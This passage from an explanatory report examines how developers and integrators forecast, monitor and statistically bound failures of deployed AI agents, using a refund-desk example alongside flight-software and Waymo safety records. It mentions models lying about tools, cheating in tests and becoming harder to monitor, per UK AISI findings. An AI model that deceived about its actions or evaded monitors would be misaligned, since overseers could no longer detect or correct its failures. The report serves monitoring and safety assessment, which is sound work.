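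The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. Even with data two years out of date, they identified which of two models would fail less often in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error on misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

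WildChat is much less useful for predicting the failures that matter most in agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found prediction errors about 37 times larger in six categories linked to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than in the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have only one or two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. An auditor could use WildChat to compare models for a general chat product, but it contains little that resembles a refund desk's conversations.

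### What an integrator can replay

The main study excluded traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's coding product Codex, and the API, which integrators' software uses to call a model. It also excluded conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to this use of their data. The study would therefore not have included traffic from the retailer's agent or most other integrators' products. Every forecast was about a new model in one product whose prompts and tools OpenAI controls, whereas the difficulty for integrators is usually that the parts of the configuration other than the model are different.

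A developer with API logs could test a candidate model by replaying past requests to it. A request typically contains the integrator's system prompt, its tool descriptions and the conversation so far, so a replay would reproduce much of the configuration without anyone having to invent it. Some failures would be visible without simulating the tools, such as the candidate asking a refund tool to send money to the wrong card.

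The developer would need to sample integrators' traffic more carefully than ChatGPT's. An integrator with 0.01% of the traffic would supply about 20 of 200,000 requests drawn at random, and 20 replies without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%. Drawing 300 requests from each integrator would lower that limit to 1% if none of the replies failed, and the developer could then weight the results by each integrator's share of use. If a customer's contract forbids the developer from reading its data, the integrator could run the replay itself and report only the counts.

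The retailer can also replay its own logs, with a mock refund tool in place of the real one. It should first replay them with its current agent and check that the failure rate matches the one in its records, since a mismatch points to a fault in the replay. It can then run the current and new configurations on the same conversations and compare the results. If the new configuration changes the harness, the retailer needs a log of the original messages and tool results, because the new harness may assemble them into a different prompt.

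With 10,000 refund requests a month, three months of logs supply 30,000 cases. If the new configuration handles all of them correctly, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in 10,000 on its failure rate for such requests. The limit covers only the one reply tested in each conversation, so the retailer should cut each conversation just before the decision to pay. It also assumes that future customers will resemble past ones. In ChatGPT, failure rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, possibly because OpenAI changed the system prompt. Recent logs are therefore safer.

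Old logs contain no calls to new tools. If the retailer adds a tool for issuing store credit, it can insert the tool's description into old requests and see whether the agent uses it when it shouldn't. But this won't reveal what customers will ask for once they know store credit exists, or how they will try to cheat. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that replay would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. For a new tool, the retailer would have to add invented requests to the replay and then release the tool to a few customers under supervision. A firm launching its first agent has no logs of its own, though it may have records of how its human staff handled the same requests.

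## Field monitoring and what it can see

A replay contains only the kinds of request that customers have already made, so some failures will first appear in real use. Field monitoring is any measurement of a system that is at least partly in use, such as reading logs, counting complaints or retesting the live product. A developer that releases a model into thousands of untested configurations often relies on field monitoring, expecting somebody to notice a failure and fix its cause before it does much harm.

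### Following a double refund

Suppose an update to the shoe retailer's harness deletes old messages, including the one that recorded a customer's refund. When the customer asks for the same refund again, the agent pays it a second time without checking the order record, where it could have found the first payment.

The failure first has to leave a usable log. The payment system will show two payments, but the harness may store the conversation as the customer saw it instead of the shortened text that reached the model. Anyone who reads that log will think the agent saw a refund and ignored it. A usable log contains the model's exact input, version and settings, and every tool call with its result.

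Somebody then has to detect the failure. The customer has no reason to complain, and a grading model that reads only the last reply will find a polite, normal confirmation. A program that compares payments with orders would catch the failure. Automated monitors also miss some of the failures they are built to find. AISI repeatedly refined a monitor for cheating in its own tests and checked it against examples people had found, but still treats the monitor's count as a lower bound.

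The next step is attribution, or finding the cause. Here there are two causes, because the harness dropped a message and the model failed to check the order. An engineer can separate them by rerunning the conversation with the message restored, then with the message removed and a different model. This takes many runs. If the agent pays twice in only 5% of runs, ten runs have a 60% chance of showing nothing wrong (0.95¹⁰), and the engineer may dismiss the case as a fluke.

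The retailer must then report the fault to someone who can fix it. It may instead add a line to its own system prompt telling the agent to check for earlier refunds, which protects only its own shop and leaves other shops unaware of the fault. If the retailer reports the fault, the harness maker can change how the harness shortens conversations, and the developer can train its next model to check the order first. Other shops stay exposed until they install the new harness or model, and after either change they need to test their configuration again.

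Losses at each step compound. Suppose that 90% of double refunds leave a usable log, staff notice 40% of those, find the right cause in half of the cases they notice, and report 30% of the diagnosed cases to the developer. The developer hears of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 5.4% of double refunds. That is plenty for a common fault, since 1,000 double refunds would produce about 54 reports and one good report may be enough. But if the fault has occurred only ten times, there is a 57% chance (0.946¹⁰) that the developer has heard nothing.

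Real cases are also less independent than this. If the harness never records the shortened text, every case is lost at the same step. If ten shops each have one double refund, all ten may dismiss it, because only someone who sees all ten refunds would notice a pattern.

### What practitioners told NIST

NIST collected practitioners' views on such problems in a report numbered AI 800-4. For this report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops held in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, and on 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' statements by theme, and Rao and colleagues sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. They arrived at six kinds of monitoring:

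| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | Example at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The system still works as intended | Share of refunds that match the order record |
| Operational | Service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Tool calls that time out on each server |
| Human factors | People get clear, high-quality output | How often customers ask for a person |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Messages that try to talk the agent out of its rules |
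| Compliance | The system follows laws, standards and policies | Refunds paid after a legal deadline |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people's lives | Groups of customers whom the agent refuses more often |

A double refund is a failure of functionality. Attendees said it was hard to set a baseline for normal performance in this category and to find reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. The retailer is better off than most because its order records supply the correct answer, while a firm whose agent gives advice has no such record.

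Fragmented logging is an operational barrier. Records of the retailer's conversation may be split among the harness maker, the cloud company, the payment provider and the owner of each external tool. These records are hard to reassemble without a shared identifier, and even with one, each company would have to agree to hand over its part.

Poor information sharing affects every kind of monitoring. One source that Rao and colleagues quote says a model's developer does not know how people use the model unless an integrator monitors that use and shares the findings. Attendees also mentioned cost, a shortage of qualified staff, competitive pressure and a lack of agreed standards as obstacles. One said it was often unclear what to monitor and how.

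The report collects opinions and doesn't measure how many failures any of these barriers hides. The workshops took place in spring 2025, before most of the agents and data terms now in use existed. Still, the attendees included model developers, integrators and outside evaluators, so probably more than one side of the industry sees the problem.

### What a developer can see in four kinds of use

A developer's view depends mainly on how customers get the model:

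| Route to the model | Conversations the developer can read | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own product | Stored conversations, within users' privacy settings | Full knowledge of the prompts, tools and harness |
| API, with retention | Often about 30 days of requests and replies | The integrator's prompt and tool descriptions, but not its business records |
| API, without retention | None, apart from exceptions such as flagged content | Results of automated safety checks |
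| Downloaded weights | None | Whatever users choose to report |

A developer controls the configuration of its own product and can see most of it. For example, Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs on its consumer plans. These conversations are the best monitored, but they come from the configuration the developer has tested most.

Under OpenAI's API terms as of November 2026, abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts and replies, and the company keeps the logs for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's default is less clear because its pages differ. *API and data retention* states that the company does not keep conversation content by default, while the older *How long do you store my organization's data?* states that automatic deletion within 30 days is standard for API users.

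Anthropic requires at least 30 days' data retention by default for its strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models, including Claude Fable 5.2. The rule also applies on cloud platforms, though on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform the data stays in the cloud provider's environment.

Thirty days of logs may not be enough to investigate errors that are found late. If the retailer checks its accounts every quarter, the developer will have deleted its copy of the logs by the time the retailer finds a double refund from the first month. The developer is also unlikely to find the refund first, because it keeps these logs mainly to catch misuse. Anthropic's new monitoring for businesses looks for signs of cyber-attacks, biological weapons work and stolen credentials, none of which resembles a double refund.

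Some customers have zero data retention, which means the developer does not store their prompts and replies after answering. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that flag forbidden uses, and it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. OpenAI makes zero-retention customers responsible for their users' compliance with its policies. It may also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models after written notice.

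When others run a model from downloaded weights, the developer sees none of the traffic. A workshop attendee told NIST that such models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract", so problems are harder to fix as well as to detect. The developer has to rely on complaints, like those that led Moonshot to check how other companies were serving K2 Thinking. Complaints can reveal a large drop in quality, but a slightly higher rate of wrong refunds would probably not prompt any.

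### Searching conversations for unknown failures

Most monitors look for failures that somebody has already described. OpenAI has also tried to find new ones by having reasoning models judge past ChatGPT conversations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes the method, which is based on the idea that people react when a model fails them, even if they don't know what went wrong.

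1. A judge looks for conversations in which the user's mood worsens.
2. It considers whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, and quotes the evidence.
3. It rates each problem from 0 (nothing wrong) to 7 (most severe).
4. Models group similar problems and summarise each group.

In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro, and the request could have meant deleting either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT chose whole rows without asking, and the user came back annoyed at losing all their data. The request and the code alone would have looked harmless, but the user's reaction exposed the fault. In another case, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer, which would have been harmless if made only once.

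Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave. Focusing on these conversations makes violations easier to find but still misses many. If the mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and those break the rules at twice the rate of the rest, they make up 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%, of the conversations that break the rules. The judge never reads the other 82% closely. The method is therefore better for discovering kinds of failure than for counting failures.

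Sheahan checked the grouped results against known differences between models. The judges found GPT-5 less colloquial than GPT-4o, as users had complained, and found fewer untrue statements in its responses. This is good evidence that the method detects common problems, but it can't show how well the method finds rare problems nobody knows about.

Stronger models were better judges. On conversations labelled by human experts, GPT-5 outperformed o3, and o3 outperformed o1, both in rating severity and in F1, the score used in Moonshot's tool-call test. These conversations included more failures than real traffic does, so false alarms made up a smaller share of flags than they would in practice. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good conversations. If 20% of the test conversations are failures, 95% of its flags are correct. If only one real conversation in 1,000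 is a failure, 7% are correct, and people or further checks have to filter out the false alarms.

A search based on worsening mood would miss the failures that cost the retailer most, because a customer who gets two refunds, or a refund for worn shoes, leaves the conversation happier. The retailer could instead have the judge start from refunds that the accounts department later questioned. Like OpenAI's main replay study, the original search also used only ChatGPT conversations whose users had allowed it, so it is weak evidence about integrators' products.

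### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

Any such search depends on what a model's words and actions reveal. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A common approach is to have one language model read another's actions, written reasoning or both, and to block an action before it causes harm.

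UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind it, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. The institute had warned of such a decline in May, in a report based partly on 25 expert interviews.

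These results come from tests before release, so they don't measure the share of failures that monitors miss in real products. They do mean a monitor's detection rate may not carry over from one model to the next. An integrator that found its monitor caught 90% of planted faults with last year's model should repeat the test after upgrading to a new one.

### Why incident reports undercount

A developer that cannot see a conversation may still learn of a failure if someone reports it. The customer who received too little money will probably complain to the shop, since few shoppers know which company trained the model. The customer who received too much will probably say nothing. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, people also stay silent when reporting is too much trouble or when they don't know they can report. A workshop attendee added that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys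 unless they are unhappy.

Legal duties aside, integrators have reasons not to report problems. A report may expose them to lawsuits, reveal trade secrets or embarrass them, while much of the benefit goes to other companies. Those willing to report may not know where to send a report. Attendees were unsure whether odd model behaviour should be reported alongside ordinary security flaws, and the literature describes no central body that receives reports of both.

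Public AI incident databases, including those run by the OECD and MIT, each use their own criteria, and "AI incident" has no settled definition. Attendees observed that collecting incidents depends heavily on news coverage. News outlets will report a robot that injures a worker, but probably not a thousand small refund errors in a thousand shops.

Some harms produce no incident that anyone could report. Suppose the retailer's agent refuses valid claims slightly more often when customers write in a second language. Each customer sees a single refusal, which might have been correct. Only a comparison across thousands of conversations would reveal the difference.

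Reports therefore work better as leads to investigate than as a measure of how often failures occur. If the number of reports doubles, the model may have become worse, more people may be using it, or the reporting form may have become easier to find. A low count is even harder to interpret, which matters for any statistical claim based on an absence of reported failures.

### The privacy case against wider logging

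Developers could see more if they kept more conversations for longer and read more of them, but this would increase the risk to users' privacy. People tell AI systems about their health, debts and legal troubles, and many of them never chose the company that trained the model. A large store of such conversations is also a target for thieves. Removing names may not be enough to protect users. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activities can identify its user.

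Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes further objections from talks with more than 100 businesses. Many work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. If they give a new supplier custody of data, they may have to notify all of their own customers and rewrite contracts.

Developers reply that some dangers can't be detected by looking at one request at a time. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes an example in which separate requests look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyber-attack. Checking each request and then deleting it would miss the pattern. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore designed systems in which software can examine related conversations without the developer's staff reading them.

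Under Anthropic's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic and sends any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic began phasing in the system in autumn 2026. Until the system is ready for them, some eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal applications, so for now some traffic to these models is not monitored over time in this way.

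In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI sees only its category and severity (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). The customer can choose to share more, for instance to appeal a decision. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse are an exception, and OpenAI keeps them for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

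Hardware can make these promises easier to check. The tools described in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI's Tetali, include confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing processes data in protected memory that the machine's operator cannot read. Remote attestation gives outsiders cryptographic evidence of what software is running there. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because they replace the program that customers had agreed to trust.

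These designs address much of the privacy objection to searching for misuse, but they are less useful for accidents. The developer could not learn from a category and a severity score that a harness had deleted a message, so attribution still depends on the customer investigating and sharing what it finds. The retailer and the developer could agree on a further signal, such as a count of refunds that exceed the price of the order, and the developer could add up the counts from every shop without reading a conversation. This would reveal the pattern that ten separate shops had dismissed, but it works only for failures that someone has already thought to count.

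## How much safety a record of use can show

Suppose that monitoring runs for years and finds no failures. The developer may then offer the record itself as evidence, on the grounds that a system which has done a job millions of times without harm will probably go on doing it safely. This argument from experience has four premises:

- The system has had enough exposure to the failure in question.
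- Somebody would have noticed the failures that occurred.
- The system has not changed since the record began.
- Future use will resemble past use.

### From 30 million uses to 300 million

By the rule of three, it takes 30 million uses without a failure (3/10⁻⁷) to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in ten million. The shoe retailer, with 10,000 refund requests a month, would need 250 years to reach that many uses.

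That figure assumes that somebody notices every failure. If people notice only a share *d* of failures, noticed failures occur at a rate of *dp*, and a clean record limits *dp* instead of *p*. Hence

*p* ≤ 3/(*dn*)

If people notice one failure in ten, the record needs 300 million uses. With only 30 million uses, the true failure rate could be as high as one in a million. At that rate, about 30 failures would have occurred, with roughly a 5% chance that nobody noticed any of them. In the earlier example of double refunds, the developer heard of only 5.4% of cases, so the record would need about 556 million uses.

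The share *d* is often a guess. A team that assumes people notice half of all failures, when they notice only a tenth, will claim a limit five times too low. Planting known faults and counting how many the staff find gives a better estimate of *d*, though real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones.

A record with a few failures can still support a claim. The 95% limit rises from 3/*n* with no failures to 4.74/*n* with one, 6.30/*n* with two and 7.75/*n* with three.

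A limit inferred from past use may no longer hold if the system or its use changes. If ten successive versions of a model share the 30 million uses equally, the current version has only three million, which by themselves support a limit of one failure in a million uses. If 1% of future uses are of a new kind that fails once in 1,000, the overall failure rate will be at least one in 100,000, a hundred times the limit that the record seemed to establish.

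### Why nobody could test flight software for long enough

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies this arithmetic to programs whose failure could kill, such as aircraft controls. The usual requirement was a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. At 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, the average time to a failure is ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years for a single copy. Running 10,000 copies together would reduce this to 114 years, but testers would still expect to see only one failure in that time, which is too few for a good estimate of the rate.

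Extrapolation shortens the time needed, but not by nearly enough. Programmers fix each bug they find, so a curve fitted to the falling failure rate might predict the corrected program's reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

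Slow systems are an exception if engineers can test them much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. A refund desk is slow in this sense. A thousand copies of the agent, each handling one simulated request a minute, would get through 30 million requests in three weeks. The difficulty is making the simulated customers realistic and checking the results. Butler and Finelli point out that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

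According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level. The standard also says that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

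### How many miles a driverless car needs

Human driving is a much lower safety standard than the one for aircraft software, so a driving record can show more. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles driverless cars would need to drive to support three kinds of claim. It used US rates for 2013 as the human benchmark.

| Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher | Miles to estimate such a rate to within 20% | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
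|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

The first column of mileages again comes from the rule of three. The mileages in the next column are much larger because the precision of an estimate depends on the number of failures observed. Estimating the failure rate to within 20% takes about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, failures, which would take 8.8 billion miles to accumulate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A safer car fails less often, so measuring its failure rate this precisely takes more miles.

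A fleet of 100 test cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would cover 275 million miles in 12.5 years and 11 billion miles in about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test-driving before release that their cars caused fewer deaths than human drivers. They also warned that the human benchmark changes over time. The US rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was 1.20 in 2024.

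### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has built up mileage that looked out of reach in 2016, mostly by running a taxi service instead of a test programme. Figures it released in September 2026 cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. They had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

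The published rates and percentages imply only three crashes with a serious injury or death, which is few enough for the limits given above to apply. All rates in this table are per million miles:

| Area | Miles (millions) | Any injury, Waymo | Any injury, humans | Serious crashes, Waymo | 95% upper limit on serious rate | Serious rate, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
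| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

For all areas together, even the upper limit on Waymo's serious-crash rate is about a seventh of the human rate. In Atlanta, the cars had no serious crashes but had not driven far enough to bring the upper limit below the human rate. The difference in any-injury crashes is clear in every area.

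Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reported that Waymo had for the first time expressed its results as a number of crashes avoided, 841 of them with injuries. Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the same 271 million miles, and subtracted the roughly 183 that its cars had. Nobody observed the avoided crashes, so the accuracy of the figure depends on the estimate for human drivers.

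### The human benchmark and its critics

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary a good deal within a city. For the any-injury figure, it assumes that police never hear of 32% of human injury crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%.

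Differences in local human driving affect the percentage reductions more than differences in Waymo's performance do. Waymo's injury rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 between areas, while the human rate varies from 1.95 to 6.71. The gap between San Francisco's 90% reduction and Los Angeles's 65% mostly reflects this variation in the human rate. The reduction also differs by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 predicted.

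The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so a self-driving car could beat it without being safer than a careful driver in a new car. Waymo defends the choice as a comparison with the status quo. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years.

In a separate comparison by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes was sceptical in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (2026), arguing that autonomous vehicle data are much harder to sort through than human crash data. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then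 You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception, but Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. To interpret either percentage, readers need to know which crashes it counts.

Another objection is that crashes are only one kind of harm. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. Likewise, a perfect record on payments at the refund desk doesn't show whether the agent refused valid claims.

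### Which claims the record supports

Waymo has driven more than enough miles to assess injuries, but not enough to assess deaths. Even if there had been no deaths, its 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

The assumption that someone notices the failures is unusually well supported here, because US regulators require Waymo to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and the cars' sensors record what happened. The remaining gap is that Waymo leaves out crashes in which its own car was not touched, to match how police count vehicles. If a Waymo stopped suddenly and two other cars collided while avoiding it, the crash would not count against Waymo.

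The totals cover a changing system because they combine every version of the software and hardware. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each comparison, and that recent versions account for most of the miles. It relies on a safety case, a structured argument with test results, to approve a new release. It does not present the crash record as proof that the cars are "safe enough".

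At most, the record supports the claim that Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than the human drivers around them on surface streets in these five areas up to mid-2026. It is weaker evidence about the next software release or a new city. It includes almost no driving in snow, because none of these cities gets much, and the comparison excludes freeways.

### "Proven in use"

Engineers often want to use a component's record in one setting as evidence of its safety in another. A "proven in use" argument holds that a component with a long, good record can go into a new product without all the evidence that a new component would need. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles, both allow such arguments. Their conditions are essentially the premises of the argument from experience. The engineer has to show that the record is long enough, that the component's owners would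 have detected dangerous failures, that the component is the same one, and that the new conditions of use are close enough to the old.

Other fields have similar rules. European transport regulators use the phrase "globally at least equivalent", and the US Food and Drug Administration accepts some products based on "substantial equivalence" to an existing one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, object that none of these principles specifies how much weight an old record should have. Assessors tend either to reuse the whole record, which can make them overconfident, or to discard it, which wastes costly evidence.

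### Starting from beliefs that an assessor can defend

In a Bayesian analysis, an assessor begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the record of use. When the record contains few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of prior, yet hardly anyone could justify a complete distribution.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that evidence can support, rather than a full prior. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method reports the least favourable conclusion that any of them gives. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to driverless cars.

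Suppose that, before any use, the retailer is 90% confident that its agent sends at most one refund in a million to the wrong card. It wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability on exactly one in a million and the other 10% just above one in 10,000, because an agent that barely misses the target is the hardest bad one to detect. After *n* correct refunds, the odds in favour of the claim are

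(0.9/0.1) × (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ / (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ

The retailer reaches 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, after about 7,500 correct refunds, instead of the 30,000 that the rule of three requires. If the retailer had started with only 10% confidence in the agent, it would need about 52,000.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driving. To show that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles lies between the two.

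The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the initial belief, which needs evidence of its own. A general impression that the model is careful would not justify 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. The retailer could verify a short program that blocks any refund to a card not on the order.

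A long record also cannot support a claim stronger than the initial belief. If the retailer has grounds to believe only that the failure rate is one in a million, no number of correct refunds will justify a claim of one in ten million by this method. Failures can also reverse the method's advantage over classical statistics. In an example with 43 deaths, the method required 79 billion miles to support a claim for which classical statistics required about five billion.

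The conclusion is cautious only for the claim the assessor calculated it for. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a different claim has a different least favourable prior. An assessor who reuses the old prior for a new claim may be too optimistic.

### From one city to another

Zhao and colleagues also considered a car that has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death and is about to move to City B. The number of further miles it needs there depends on how confident the assessor is that B is no more dangerous for it than A:

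| Confidence that City B is no worse | Further miles needed in City B without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

One per cent of doubt adds 19 million miles to the mileage required. With 20% doubt, City B needs more than twice the mileage that was enough in City A, which seems absurd for a car with a good record. This is because the assessor began with a strong belief about the failure rate in City A, but for City B had only the comparison between the two cities.

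A very long record in City A can even increase the number of miles needed in City B. The longer the car drives in City A without a death, the more probable it becomes that the city is easy for it, in which case its record there has little bearing on City B.

### A thousand winter scenarios for 120 summer ones

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, writing in August 2026, supplied the missing belief about the new setting. In their example the car and the city stay the same and the season changes from winter to summer. The unit of exposure is a scenario, a short sequence of events on the road. The assessor holds three beliefs in advance:

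- With 80% confidence, the car fails in at most one winter scenario in 10,000.
- With 80% confidence, it fails in at most one summer scenario in 10,000.
- With 90% confidence, its summer failure rate is no higher than its winter rate.

The claim is that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000, and the evidence is a number of winter and summer scenarios without a failure. For a given prior that fits the beliefs, each possible pair of winter and summer failure rates has a weight equal to its prior probability times the chance that it would produce the whole failure-free record. The confidence in the claim under that prior is the total weight of the pairs that satisfy the claim, divided by the total weight of all pairs. The final answer is the lowest confidence given by any prior that fits the beliefs.

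After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones, the published confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. The researchers estimate that those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Each further winter scenario adds less than the one before, and the beliefs behind the calculation limit how much winter driving can contribute in total.

The published confidence levels seem slightly too high to be worst cases. A prior that puts 80% on a summer rate of exactly one in 10,000 and 20% on a rate just above one in 1,000 can satisfy all three beliefs. After 200 clean summer scenarios, this prior gives a confidence of 82.7%, below the published 84.4%. The paper omits the proof of its theorem, so the figure of 120 is best treated as approximate.

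The 90% belief also needs scrutiny. In the example it rests on a fall in adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, from 14% of driving in winter to 9% in summer. That fall makes the belief reasonable but doesn't establish the figure of 90%, since a car that handles rain well but low sun badly could do worse in summer. A retailer that moved its agent from shoes to electronics would find such a belief harder to defend, because expensive goods may attract more fraud. The method also assumes that the system stays the same, and the researchers leave software updates to future work.

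### When the log leaves out the kind of failure

These calculations also depend on how much detail the record contains. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to override a driverless car's planned movement. The monitor can fail by stepping in when there is no danger or by missing a real one. Some logs record which kind of failure occurred, while others record only that the monitor failed.

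Omitting the type of failure from the log makes no difference if the monitor has never failed, but it can matter a great deal after one failure. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many more correct decisions the monitor would then need before an assessor regained 95% confidence in it. When the failure followed about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who knew its type needed about ten trillion more, roughly a thousand times as many as when the log omitted the type.

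Knowing which kind of failure occurred can make it harder to regain confidence in a monitor. The evidence may be consistent with the belief that a reliable monitor sometimes steps in needlessly but almost never misses a danger. Under that belief, a single missed danger is strong evidence that the monitor is unreliable. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred cannot draw that conclusion, so a calculation meant to be cautious is too optimistic. Unless other evidence rules out such beliefs, no amount of further success restores the lost confidence.

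When the log doesn't record the types of failure, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible split of the failures among those types and keeping the lowest answer. The retailer could avoid the problem by logging wrong payments and wrongly refused claims separately instead of counting both as complaints. They assume that whatever the log does record is accurate, so their analysis does not cover failures mistakenly recorded as successes.

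They also tested the assumption that each decision is independent of the last. When they allowed for some doubt about it, confidence rose at first as correct decisions accumulated, but eventually fell. A long run without errors may mean only that the cases were easy. A refund desk, for example, could have a clean record because the people who know how to cheat it have not yet arrived.

### A chatbot's record and an agent that can pay

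Suppose a vendor offers the retailer a support agent that can issue refunds. The vendor reports, as evidence of safety, that the same model has handled 30 million conversations as a chatbot and has never sent money to the wrong card. The rule of three seems to put the failure rate below one in ten million.

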